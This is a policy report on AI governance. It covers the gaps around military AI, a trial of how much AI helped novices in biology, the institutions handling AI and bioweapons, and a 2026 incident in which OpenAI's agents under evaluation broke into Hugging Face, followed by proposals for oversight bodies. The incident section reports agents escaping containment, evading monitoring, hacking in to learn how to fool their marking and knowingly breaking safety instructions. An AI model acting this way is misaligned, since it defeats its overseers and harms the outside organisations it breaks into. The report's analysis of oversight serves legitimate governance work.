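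Governments discuss military AI elsewhere. The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) issued a "Call to Action" in 2023 and a "Blueprint for Action" in 2024, and diplomats negotiate over autonomous weapons under the UN's 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.

This division between civilian and military uses works for a farmers' chatbot or a missile's guidance system, but it works badly for a model that finds flaws in software. A bank can use such a model to protect itself, and an army can use it to break into a power station's computers. The UN panel may study the bank's use and a military forum may discuss the army's, but neither covers both. The Assembly also didn't define "military purposes", so it is unclear whether the term covers intelligence agencies or criminal groups paid by governments. In the Delphi study, "weapons and cyberattacks" included both states'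 weapons programmes and individuals' misuse of public tools. More experts named it among their three main concerns than any other risk, yet the UN's main AI bodies can discuss only part of it.

The panel could narrow the gap without a new mandate by assessing what models can do, regardless of who uses them. It already does this to some extent in its preliminary report, when discussing biological weapons.

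Luo (2026) examines a related gap in international law concerning "grey-zone" operations, which are hostile acts that fall short of a use of force. For operations that use AI, Luo would rely on due diligence, a state's duty to take reasonable steps to stop people from using its territory to harm other countries. Luo argues against stretching the legal meaning of force to cover these operations, and against waiting until the damage is done and then arguing about liability. Compute providers would help states meet this duty by identifying customers, keeping records, reporting certain high-risk activity and sometimes suspending access.

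These checks suit models with both civilian and military uses, because a provider can apply them before anyone knows what a customer intends. They would do little about a government that trains models in its own military data centres. Only the military forums can address that case, and they have no inspectors.

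## AI and biological weapons: one risk, several institutions

Several existing institutions could help deal with the risk that someone uses AI to make a biological weapon. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has banned these weapons since 1975. The World Health Organization (WHO) deals with outbreaks, whatever their cause. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) also has a role, because toxins, the poisons that living things make, fall under both the biological and the chemical weapons treaties. The national AI institutes can test the models. Governments haven't put any of these institutions in charge of the AI side of the risk, and some of the work isn't assigned to any of them.

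### How much AI helped 153 novices

The main fear is that AI could give untrained people skills that normally take years to learn. Leading models outscore experts on some written biology tests, but these tests can't show whether a beginner could do the laboratory work with a model's help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial to test this.

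Researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally catch dangerous requests. Everyone worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus, and the staff who marked the results didn't know who had used AI.

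Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The AI group did better on some other measures. In that group, 69% grew cells, compared with 55% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success in a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range is wide, from 0.74 times, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62 times.

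This is only weak evidence that the models were safe. The researchers had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. With so few successes, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The researchers also supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did not have to combine the separate tasks into one project. Above all, the trial tested models from mid-2025, which are now far behind the best ones. Hong and colleagues themselves warn against using the trial to estimate the worst case.

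The trial also can't show what AI adds for trained scientists. In August 2026 the chair of the BWC talks in Geneva pointed to recent reports that people had used AI to design viruses not seen in nature, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Governments therefore need tests with both experts and novices, repeated as the models improve.

### Four institutions and their work on AI

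| Institution | People and money | Powers | Work on AI in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BWC and its support unit | Four staff | States can ask the UN Security Council to investigate a breach; no inspectors | Negotiating a scientific advisory body |
| WHO | An advisory group of 20 on research that could be misused | Advises governments and coordinates the response to outbreaks | Guidance for governments; talks with journal publishers |
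| OPCW | €82.9 million budget for 2026; its own inspectors | Inspects chemical sites, but has no authority over viruses or bacteria | An expert group with 16 recommendations |
| AI institutes | About 90 technical staff at the British one in August 2025 | Mostly test by consent; the EU's AI Office can demand access | Testing models |

The BWC has 189 member states but no organisation to implement it, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025). The unit mainly runs meetings and collects the states' yearly reports on their laboratories, outbreaks and vaccine plants. The most reports it has received in a year is 113, so many states don't send one. In 2022 the members agreed to enlarge the unit from three people to four.

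They also set up a working group to strengthen the treaty, whose main projects include a scientific advisory mechanism. The InterAcademy Partnership (IAP), a network of science academies, had tried out the idea in February 2024, when it brought 38 experts from 32 countries to Trieste to assess AI. The experts concluded that the treaty needed a continuous review of the subject. Under the current draft of the mechanism, experts would serve in a personal capacity and report to the member states every year. They could also form temporary groups on particular subjects, and AI would be an obvious choice for the first.

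By late August 2026, delegations had agreed on 93.5% of the working group's text, at least informally. But the group decides by consensus, and any state can withdraw its agreement if the whole text fails. CBW Events reports that Iran and Russia had objected in recent sessions, and that in August the United States alone opposed wording on a fair geographical spread of experts. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

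The working group's last session opened on 7 December 2026. In a video message that day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that the treaty had no permanent body to assess new science and no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). Even if the session succeeds, the member states must still approve the result at a conference in 2027, and the next such conference after that is not until 2032.

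The OPCW is much better equipped. It plans 210 inspections of the chemical industry in 2026 and spends about 40% of its budget on verification (OPCW (2025)). It also regularly tests its approved laboratories. During 2025 an OPCW group of 15 experts studied AI. The EU and the United States helped pay for the group, and China hosted one of its meetings, so rival powers can evidently still cooperate on a narrow technical subject.

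In OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the group recommends that the organisation hire data scientists and software engineers, draw up a list of warning signs of misuse for national authorities, and talk to companies that sell AI tools for chemistry. Several other recommendations are about using AI in the OPCW's own work, for instance to process the declarations that states submit. None of the group's recommendations would have the OPCW test general-purpose models for dangerous abilities.

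WHO has worked mainly through advice. WHO's *Technical Advisory Group on the Responsible Use of the Life Sciences* lists AI among the fields its 20 members should cover. WHO (2026) explains to governments how to use its guidance on research that could do harm as well as good. In September 2025 WHO also discussed such research with scientific publishers, who must decide what is safe to print. WHO's *Governance of dual-use research* lists AI as one of the difficulties publishers face.

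Critics of WHO's treaty work say it has given AI less attention. WHO's members are negotiating an annex to the Pandemic Agreement on sharing samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens. Third World Network reports that in February 2026 more than two dozen scientific organisations and researchers wrote that the draft failed to address new threats from AI. They feared that the sharing system could create new pandemic risks.

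Of the four, only the AI institutes routinely test models, but little of the work they have published together covers biology.

### Dividing the risk by stage

A biological attack involving AI would have several stages, each offering a chance to prevent or limit harm. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* names three points of control: AI models, screening of synthetic DNA orders, and outbreak surveillance. The table adds the response to an attack and shows who seems best placed to act at each stage.

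| Stage | Task | Best placed | Ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model ability | Find out how much a model helps, before its release | AI institutes, working with biologists | One owner, mostly without legal powers |
| Access to materials | Check who is buying and what they order | National authorities and suppliers | No international owner |
| Detection | Notice an unusual outbreak and report it | WHO and national health services | One clear owner |
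| Response: health | Treat people and contain the disease | WHO and national health services | One clear owner |
| Response: security | Establish whether someone caused the outbreak and help the victims | BWC states and the Security Council | Two or more owners |

The largest gap in oversight is access to materials. The Biological Weapons Convention forbids its members to help anyone acquire biological weapons and requires them to prevent acquisition on their own territory, but each state decides how. A buyer with bad intentions can therefore order DNA from a country where suppliers don't have to check their customers. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons can inspect relevant chemical sites, which gives it some oversight of toxins, but no equivalent body carries out inspections for viruses and bacteria.

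Member states are unlikely to close this gap soon. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes transfer controls as among the most disputed subjects in the Geneva talks. Some states want easier access to biological materials and technology for peaceful purposes, while others insist on their right to refuse exports. States might agree more easily on a common standard for screening customers than on a list of banned exports, because a legitimate laboratory in any country could pass the check.

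Too many institutions could be responsible for the security response. WHO would be among the first to study a strange outbreak, but its staff need the affected government's cooperation, which they could lose by treating the outbreak site as a crime scene. A state that suspects an attack can go to the Security Council, where a veto could block an investigation. The UN Secretary-General has a separate procedure for investigating alleged use. Article VII of the BWC promises help to victims of a violation, but more than 50 years after the treaty was written, its members are still negotiating how to provide it. UNODA's *Operationalizing Article VII of the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026) covers that effort up to the current talks.

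Warnings also have no set route from one stage to the next. Suppose an AI institute finds that an open-weight model gives novices real help. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that nobody can recall such a model after its release, and that users can remove its safeguards. DNA suppliers and health services would be the remaining defences, so they would need to hear of the finding quickly, but no institution is responsible for telling them. The BWC's support unit has neither the staff nor the mandate to assess the institute's test.

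### Who should judge the models

People who favour the biological bodies can say that a test depends on the quality of its questions, and that writing good ones takes expertise in biology. An engineer may be alarmed by a fluent answer that any textbook contains, or miss a short hint that would save a specialist months. The biological bodies also have an advantage in membership, because all five permanent members of the Security Council belong to the BWC, including China and Russia, which aren't in the network of AI institutes.

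But knowledge of the hazard isn't enough to predict how much a model will help its users. Before the trial, biology experts and skilled forecasters estimated that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish the core tasks, and both estimates were much too high. Finding out requires an experiment, but the biological bodies have no models, few AI staff and no agreements with developers.

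AI institutes can get the models, sometimes with the safeguards off, but to repeat a trial like this one they would also need laboratory biologists and a suitable laboratory. Some of their staff would need security clearances too, because governments classify some of what they know about biological weapons. A tester who can't see that material can't tell how close a model's answer comes to it. A government can solve this by clearing its own staff, but those clearances don't entitle them to see another country's secrets.

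On balance, the AI institutes should run the tests, with biologists from their own governments. A body of 189 states would be a poor place to keep the models' dangerous answers, and its members would probably argue for months over each result.

### Joint teams, shared tests and a lead institution

Joint teams are the quickest remedy. Hong and colleagues came mostly from Active Site, the organisation that ran the trial, but one of them also worked at METR. Specialists in virology, biosecurity and national security advised on the design and cleared the paper for publication. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, was one of the funders and had a seat on the advisory board, but funders had no authority over the design. A government team could have the same mix of skills and be publicly funded. WHO or the OPCW could lend specialists, who would help write the questions but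 not see the answers.

Sharing evaluations would make large trials affordable. Participants in the trial spent roughly 23,000 hours in the laboratory, and the results appeared six months after it ended. No institute can do that for every new model, but several together could pay for one large trial a year and use it to check which quick written tests predict real performance. They would then run those tests on each important model before its release. Countries outside the group could receive a grade, such as "no meaningful help" or "substantial help to novices", without the questions or transcripts. Those countries would have to trust the testers, so at least two institutes should grade each model separately.

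A grade is useful only if it leads to action. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Panjabi (2026) calls for clear triggers for action instead of voluntary safeguards. A bad grade could, for instance, oblige the institute to warn DNA suppliers and health agencies within a day. Governments could agree on this without a new treaty. That matters because in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, Lewis (2026) dismisses calls for an international agreement on AI and biological weapons as "disconnected from reality", and the slow progress in Geneva gives that view some support.

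None of the four institutions could do the whole job, although a single lead would be answerable for the gaps. The OPCW has the best technical staff for weapons inspections, but among biological weapons it covers only toxins. WHO would risk losing the trust of health ministries if it also policed weapons, and the institutes have no role once people fall ill. It makes more sense to name a lead for each stage and have one body check every year that warnings move between the leads.

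The BWC's planned advisory mechanism would suit that task, since all the main powers would receive its reports. It would need more than four people to support it, and many delegations would need help to use its findings, because some have only one person at the talks. If the negotiations fail, WHO's advisory group could do the yearly check in the meantime. The group has the scientific range, but no authority under the BWC to ask states how they have responded to a warning.

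## The July 2026 break-in by AI agents: who investigated and who responded

In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, an incident that tested several of these institutions at once. OpenAI was measuring how well the agents could hack at the time, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. No human directed the individual steps. The direct harm was small. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the agents reached five customer datasets and that Hugging Face found no effect on its other customer-facing models and data. But OpenAI took about a week to discover that the attackers were its own agents.

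### How the companies found out

OpenAI had an early warning on 27 June, when a monitoring tool raised an alert that staff traced to agents using an improvised message board, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July, during a later set of tests.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion within days and made it public on 16 July. In *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company blamed an autonomous agent system but could not name the model behind it. It had already called in outside forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement. Its own team had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse, but the commercial models it tried first refused to help because their safety filters couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from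 someone carrying one out. The team instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers. A public investigator would face the same problem unless it had a suitable model ready.

*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later an internal tool raised an alert, and on 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible. It announced this on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure.

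### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI chose its own outside investigators. OpenAI (2026) names the security company CrowdStrike, which helped check what the agents had done on the affected networks, and METR and Redwood Research, which studied the agents' behaviour. It doesn't mention any government AI institute taking part in the investigation.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of the investigation. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices between 29 July and 16 August. They received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. This was far too much to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they called "often-unreliable". They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about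 $400,000.

Their report, published on 26 August, corrected OpenAI's July statement that the agents broke in to get the answers to their test. METR found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and broke in mainly to learn how the automatic marking worked, so that they could fool it. A developer who believed OpenAI's explanation might only have hidden the answers better.

OpenAI shared a lot but fixed the dates under study and excluded its own investigation, its planned repairs and a later compromise of its infrastructure. It could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR could tell readers whether the cuts mattered. METR acknowledged that its concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had influenced some of its decisions about the text. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the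 forum LessWrong wanted an outside body to have the access that the US National Transportation Safety Board gets after an air crash.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, ideally through independent researchers.

### What governments did

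Both companies are American, but the US government had no established process for developers to report such an incident. Members of Congress introduced two bills on 23 July, as UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026) explains. One would require developers of certain powerful systems to keep a way to shut them down. The other includes independent audits and incident reporting.

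The White House began designing a reporting process only in October, after a different incident. Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that an Anthropic model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. A White House task force then told developers to disclose incidents immediately, and three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling them.

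California already had a reporting law, but state officials said the break-in fell below its threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The law, SB 53, requires a loss of control to be reported mainly when it kills or injures someone. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance instead. His office subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September and sued on 16 November. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents during tests in more than 80 incidents, but had disclosed only 27 publicly. California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant, the surrender of profits, and court orders to change OpenAI's practices. The orders would matter more to a company of OpenAI's size than the penalties, unless the court counts a great many violations.

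Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). An OpenAI spokesman said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

OpenAI notified the EU, whose AI Office later sent it formal questions. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the AI Act covered this incident but may not cover future ones, because the law is vague about how serious an incident has to be to require reporting. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI sent no formal report on a separate incident, known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. GovAI points out that no one in the EU has to commission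 an independent investigation, even when an incident is reported.

The OECD's monitor logged the break-in on the day of OpenAI's announcement. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an AI-generated summary, states that no customer data was stolen, which is hard to reconcile with the five datasets that the agents reached. A later summary, OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026), mentions an investigation by Alabama but conflates incidents at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. The monitor is useful for learning that an incident has occurred, but it is not a reliable source for the details.

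The UN Security Council discussed loss of control on 23 September, when it heard from the heads of AI companies. Yoshua Bengio, the UN panel's co-chair, called for licences for frontier AI, a recommendation the panel itself couldn't have made, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026). At the end of November, companies were still deciding how, when and what to report after such incidents (Fischer and Presta, 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*).

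### The UN panel's brief

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its brief on the break-in, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), two days before the Security Council met. The brief defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Whether OpenAI lost control in this sense is debatable. Hugging Face stopped the activity on its own systems, but OpenAI didn't know about the attack for about a week, and the attack wound down after many of the agents' runs had ended.

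Bengio said researchers had long warned of three conditions for loss of control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He said all three had now occurred together in a real system. The panel's immediate lesson was that OpenAI had neglected basic cybersecurity, but it was more concerned that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do.

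The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, relies on the companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and wider research, so the limits that OpenAI set for METR also limited what the panel could learn. The brief does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when one might happen. It also leaves open whether today's safeguards will work against agents that understand and can plan around them.

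The panel also raises the possibility that AI safety now concerns collective security as well as how companies are run, because a local failure could spread across borders. This is a large claim to draw from an attack that did little damage and involved one American company's agents and another American company, since collective security is the Security Council's responsibility. The panel has a stronger argument for sharing information: no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern. Governments could share information without treating each escape as a threat to peace.

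Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the brief treats a failure of corporate oversight as a technical problem and sidelines corporate liability. The objection is partly unfair, since the panel does blame poor security. But the panel can't establish who at OpenAI made which decision, and METR couldn't examine that either. California's lawsuit may be the first proceeding to examine it.

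### Who could have led

| Institution | Mandate | Expertise | Access | First public step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its own systems | Strong | Full | 21 July |
| Hugging Face | Its own systems | Strong on the intrusion | Its own records | 16 July |
| METR and Redwood | OpenAI's invitation | Strong on agents' behaviour | What OpenAI shared | 26 August |
| European AI Office | EU law, enforceable from 2 August | Small technical team | Documents it can demand | Talks by 31 July |
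| California | State law | Mainly legal | Subpoena | September |
| UN scientific panel | Assessing evidence | Broad | Published material and research | 21 September |
| UN Security Council | Peace and security | None of its own | Testimony | 23 September |

OpenAI came closest to having everything an investigation needed, but it was investigating itself. Among governments, the United States was best placed because both companies are based there and its AI institute has testers, but it would have needed a law letting those testers enter OpenAI's offices without an invitation. Few other countries are ready to step in. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

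Four months before the break-in, Mengesha (2026) described much of this problem in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Developers' safety policies cover the prevention of failures at length but include little on how companies and governments should respond together when prevention fails. Mengesha attributes this to incentives, since the developer pays for the preparation while others get most of the benefit.

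Mengesha proposes a public registry of response plans. An independent panel would write scenarios, such as agents escaping from a test and entering another company's systems. Developers, cloud companies and public agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The registry's staff would compare the plans and look for gaps. A company might also have to post a bond, which it would lose if it didn't act as promised.

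With such a plan in place in July, OpenAI's staff could have known which alerts required them to stop a test, and Hugging Face could have had a number to call at every major developer. The plan would not have helped OpenAI recognise its own agents. Mengesha also expects companies to resist because a published trigger takes away their freedom to decide case by case, though the alert of 27 June is a good argument for taking away some of that freedom.

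### What an air accident inquiry would have required

The UN panel reviewed aviation, among other fields, for ideas. Aviation's rules for accident investigation are in Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, the 1944 treaty that created the UN's aviation agency. The country where an accident happens normally leads the investigation, though it can delegate the work. It must notify the countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, as well as the airline's home country. Each can appoint a representative with the right to examine the wreckage, see the evidence and comment on the draft report. Engineers from the manufacturer and the airline can take part as advisers. A country whose citizens died can send an expert, who has fewer rights.

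Under Annex 13, the only purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents. Courts and prosecutors can decide who is to blame, but only in separate proceedings. The rules restrict the release of cockpit recordings and witness statements for purposes other than the investigation.

| | METR at OpenAI | Under the aviation rules |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | OpenAI set it | The investigating authority sets it |
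| Participants | Researchers whom OpenAI invited | Countries with a link to the aircraft, with company advisers |
| Final text | METR's, after possible cuts by OpenAI | The authority's, after comments from the other countries |
| Timing | About six weeks after the attack | Preliminary report within 30 days; final report within a year if possible |
| Follow-up | OpenAI's repairs were out of scope | Authorities that receive a recommendation must reply within 90 days |

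Under similar rules, an American AI investigator would have led the investigation, with engineers from both companies as advisers. The investigator could have asked why staff let the evaluation continue in June. Other countries could have joined if their companies or citizens had suffered harm.

Separating safety investigations from inquiries into blame would be valuable but controversial. Boone reports that Bonta used OpenAI's own reports about agents evading its monitoring as evidence against the company. Other developers may conclude that they should publish less. GovAI therefore recommends trying "safe harbor" arrangements, which protect companies that report early and candidly. Tucker and colleagues would probably see this as one more way to avoid liability. The aviation rules show that a country can run both kinds of inquiry if prosecutors gather most of their own evidence.

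The air-crash model fits AI incidents poorly in other respects. A plane crash is obvious and happens in one place, whereas these agents used accounts on several online services without their developer noticing. Large aircraft carry standard flight recorders, but AI developers decide for themselves what to log. GovAI wants governments to specify which data developers must keep and to make it easier to identify whose agent did something. If a final report takes a year, the developer may have replaced the model by then. Governments also don't always follow the aviation rules. Claims Journal's *Publication of Air Crash Probes Falls Short, Safety Advocates Say* (2026) reports that national agencies have published too few accident reports.

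### What the nuclear event scale would have required

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, which the IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced in 1990, gives the public a quick idea of how serious an event is. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents, with each level roughly ten times as severe as the one below it. Chernobyl and Fukushima were level 7. Countries rate their own events, and the IAEA asks them to report anything at level 2 or above within 24 hours.

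The scale covers harm to people and the environment, failures of containment inside a plant, and failures of the safety layers that prevent accidents. Its coverage of safety layers, which allows an event to reach level 3 without hurting anyone, is the feature most worth copying. The July break-in would rate low for harm but fairly high for failed safeguards, because the agents left an environment that OpenAI considered isolated and OpenAI's monitoring didn't catch them in time. California's threshold didn't cover the incident because it depends so heavily on harm.

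A nuclear-style scale would have required the US government to publish a provisional rating and notify other countries soon after OpenAI's announcement. Until that announcement, nobody knew whose incident it was. The government would also have been rating one of its own leading companies, and might have been tempted to be lenient. First ratings can be badly wrong even when officials are honest. Japan rated Fukushima at 4, then 5, and raised it to 7 a month after the accident.

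A scale for AI incidents would therefore be more useful for deciding which incidents need an investigator than for ranking disasters. No accident board could spend a year investigating each of OpenAI's 80 or more incidents. Governments could start by requiring an independent investigation whenever an AI agent breaks into an outside organisation's systems, however little damage it does.

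## The 2026 calls for a new oversight body and the case for a network

On 21 September 2026, the day the UN panel published its brief on the break-in, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission called for tighter control of frontier AI. They asked UN member states to consider creating an institution that could set standards, help verify them, and call governments together when a model becomes dangerously capable. Britain announced its own plan two months later. Critics of a central institution would rather connect the national AI institutes and build their skills.

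### What the leaders asked for

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, led the initiative. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), the leaders wrote that AI systems had recently got round testing safeguards and entered real systems without permission, which is a fair description of the July incidents. They addressed three groups:

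- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release, and give qualified outside evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can get scientific expertise and trusted evaluations.
- UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an institution to set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

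A capability threshold is a stated level of AI ability that triggers extra duties or a meeting of states. The leaders gave no example, but one might be the ability to carry out a serious cyberattack without human help.

The leaders chose cautious words, since a promise to "explore" an institution commits nobody to creating one. An institution that enables verification could write the procedures and leave the inspections to others, without the inspectors and rights of entry it would need to verify compliance itself. The request to companies is also odd, because only governments can make testing mandatory, and the leaders did not promise to pass laws. They also left open who would set the thresholds, what states would do once they had met, and who would pay.

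Some campaigners wanted faster action. *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement* (Brakel, 2026) was the response from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology. Recursive self-improvement means using AI to build better AI. An institution that governments have only agreed to explore can't limit it immediately.

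### Who signed

The launch list had 22 leaders from 20 countries, according to *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The 22 included Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, and Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The list had grown to 21 countries by 22 September, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, and to 26 three days later, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026). By mid-October more than 30 had signed, according to Komaitis (2026) in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*.

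The coalition, which Komaitis calls mostly European, also includes Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. At least three of its first 20 countries (Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa) have also signed the agreement on the Shanghai organisation, so their governments evidently see no conflict between the two.

On 22 September, Stanciuc found six large AI powers missing: the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India. The absence of the United States and China matters most, because nearly nine in ten notable AI models come from those two countries.

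Half of the members of the AI institutes' testing network signed at the launch: Australia, Canada, the EU, Kenya and Singapore. The British and American governments, whose institutes have agreements to test leading closed models, did not sign. The proposed body would therefore have started with several experienced evaluators but little access to the models its founders worry about.

Some developers have since accepted part of the agenda. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that governments, researchers and some of the largest AI companies met in Paris on 9 November and pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents.

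### Britain's Manchester Compact

On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of MPs that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain presides over the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
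- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

In the announcement, Burnham offered other countries the help of the UK AI Security Institute rather than proposing a new organisation. The institute had written to the prime minister about the growing risks the day before, and it will publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Britain's plan therefore has technical staff from the start, although they work for one government.

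The G20's other advantage is its membership, which includes all six of the powers missing in September. But the group has no permanent staff, and its declarations aren't binding. The Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* notes that the members adopted their Johannesburg declaration without American support, and treats this as a sign that cooperation can go ahead without everyone. That may be true of development aid or digital skills, but it is less true of controls on frontier models, since most of the leading developers are American.

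President Trump rejects the global AI rules that Burnham wants, according to Stan's *'Rise to this moment'* (2026). Burnham has been building an AI defence partnership with Washington, which gives Britain a reason to avoid a public quarrel. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) concludes that Britain can lead on guardrails against loss of control but needs support from the United States and China. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, identifies two further obstacles, disagreements inside the British government and a very tight timetable.

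A second problem with the timetable is the long wait for the Manchester summit when the technology changes within months. Barker (2026) points out in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* that the summit is in November 2027.

Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law. Britain could strengthen its case by legislating first, because Burnham is asking other countries to let independent experts check developers while Britain's own institute still depends on developers' consent. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so a British law could give the institute a right of access to at least one leading developer.

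According to Enikos, Burnham hopes to repeat what Gordon Brown did after the 2008 financial crisis, when Britain last chaired the G20. The comparison suggests a fairly modest institution. The Financial Stability Board, which the G20 created in 2009, coordinates national regulators and reviews how they apply common standards, but it can't fine a bank or overrule a government.

### Four possible institutions

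*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) describes four models for bodies that governments might build. The table lists the models and the people each would need.

| Model | Main task | Precedent | Expertise | Closest body in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Establish what scientists agree on about benefits and risks | The UN's climate panel | Researchers from many fields who can weigh published evidence | UN scientific panel |
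| Advanced AI Governance Organisation | Set standards, help states apply them and perhaps monitor compliance | The UN's aviation agency, the IAEA | Engineers, lawyers and trainers; also model evaluators and inspectors if it monitors | None; the AI institutes and the European AI Office do parts of the job |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Give more countries access to advanced AI | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | Engineers who can build or adapt models, and people who know local needs | The Shanghai organisation, in part |
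| AI Safety Project | Do large-scale research on making AI safe | CERN, the particle physics laboratory | Leading safety researchers, with computing power and access to advanced models | None; the AI institutes do some of this research |

The institution proposed in the September call mostly fits the second model. If it only wrote standards, it could borrow staff from the institutes and open fairly soon. If it inspected developers, it would compete with the institutes for the same few evaluators, as the European AI Office already does. Because it must convene states, it would also need duty officers who can judge a warning at night and diplomats who can get ministers to a meeting, roles that the four models don't emphasise.

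Research would be the hardest part to staff. Ho and colleagues warned that an AI Safety Project might draw safety researchers away from the companies building the models, where their work may have more direct effect. They also worried that the Collaborative would spread dangerous abilities along with wider access. These are reasons to set up the institutions separately, since staff who promote access to a technology would be poorly placed to judge whether it is safe.

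### The arguments over one central body

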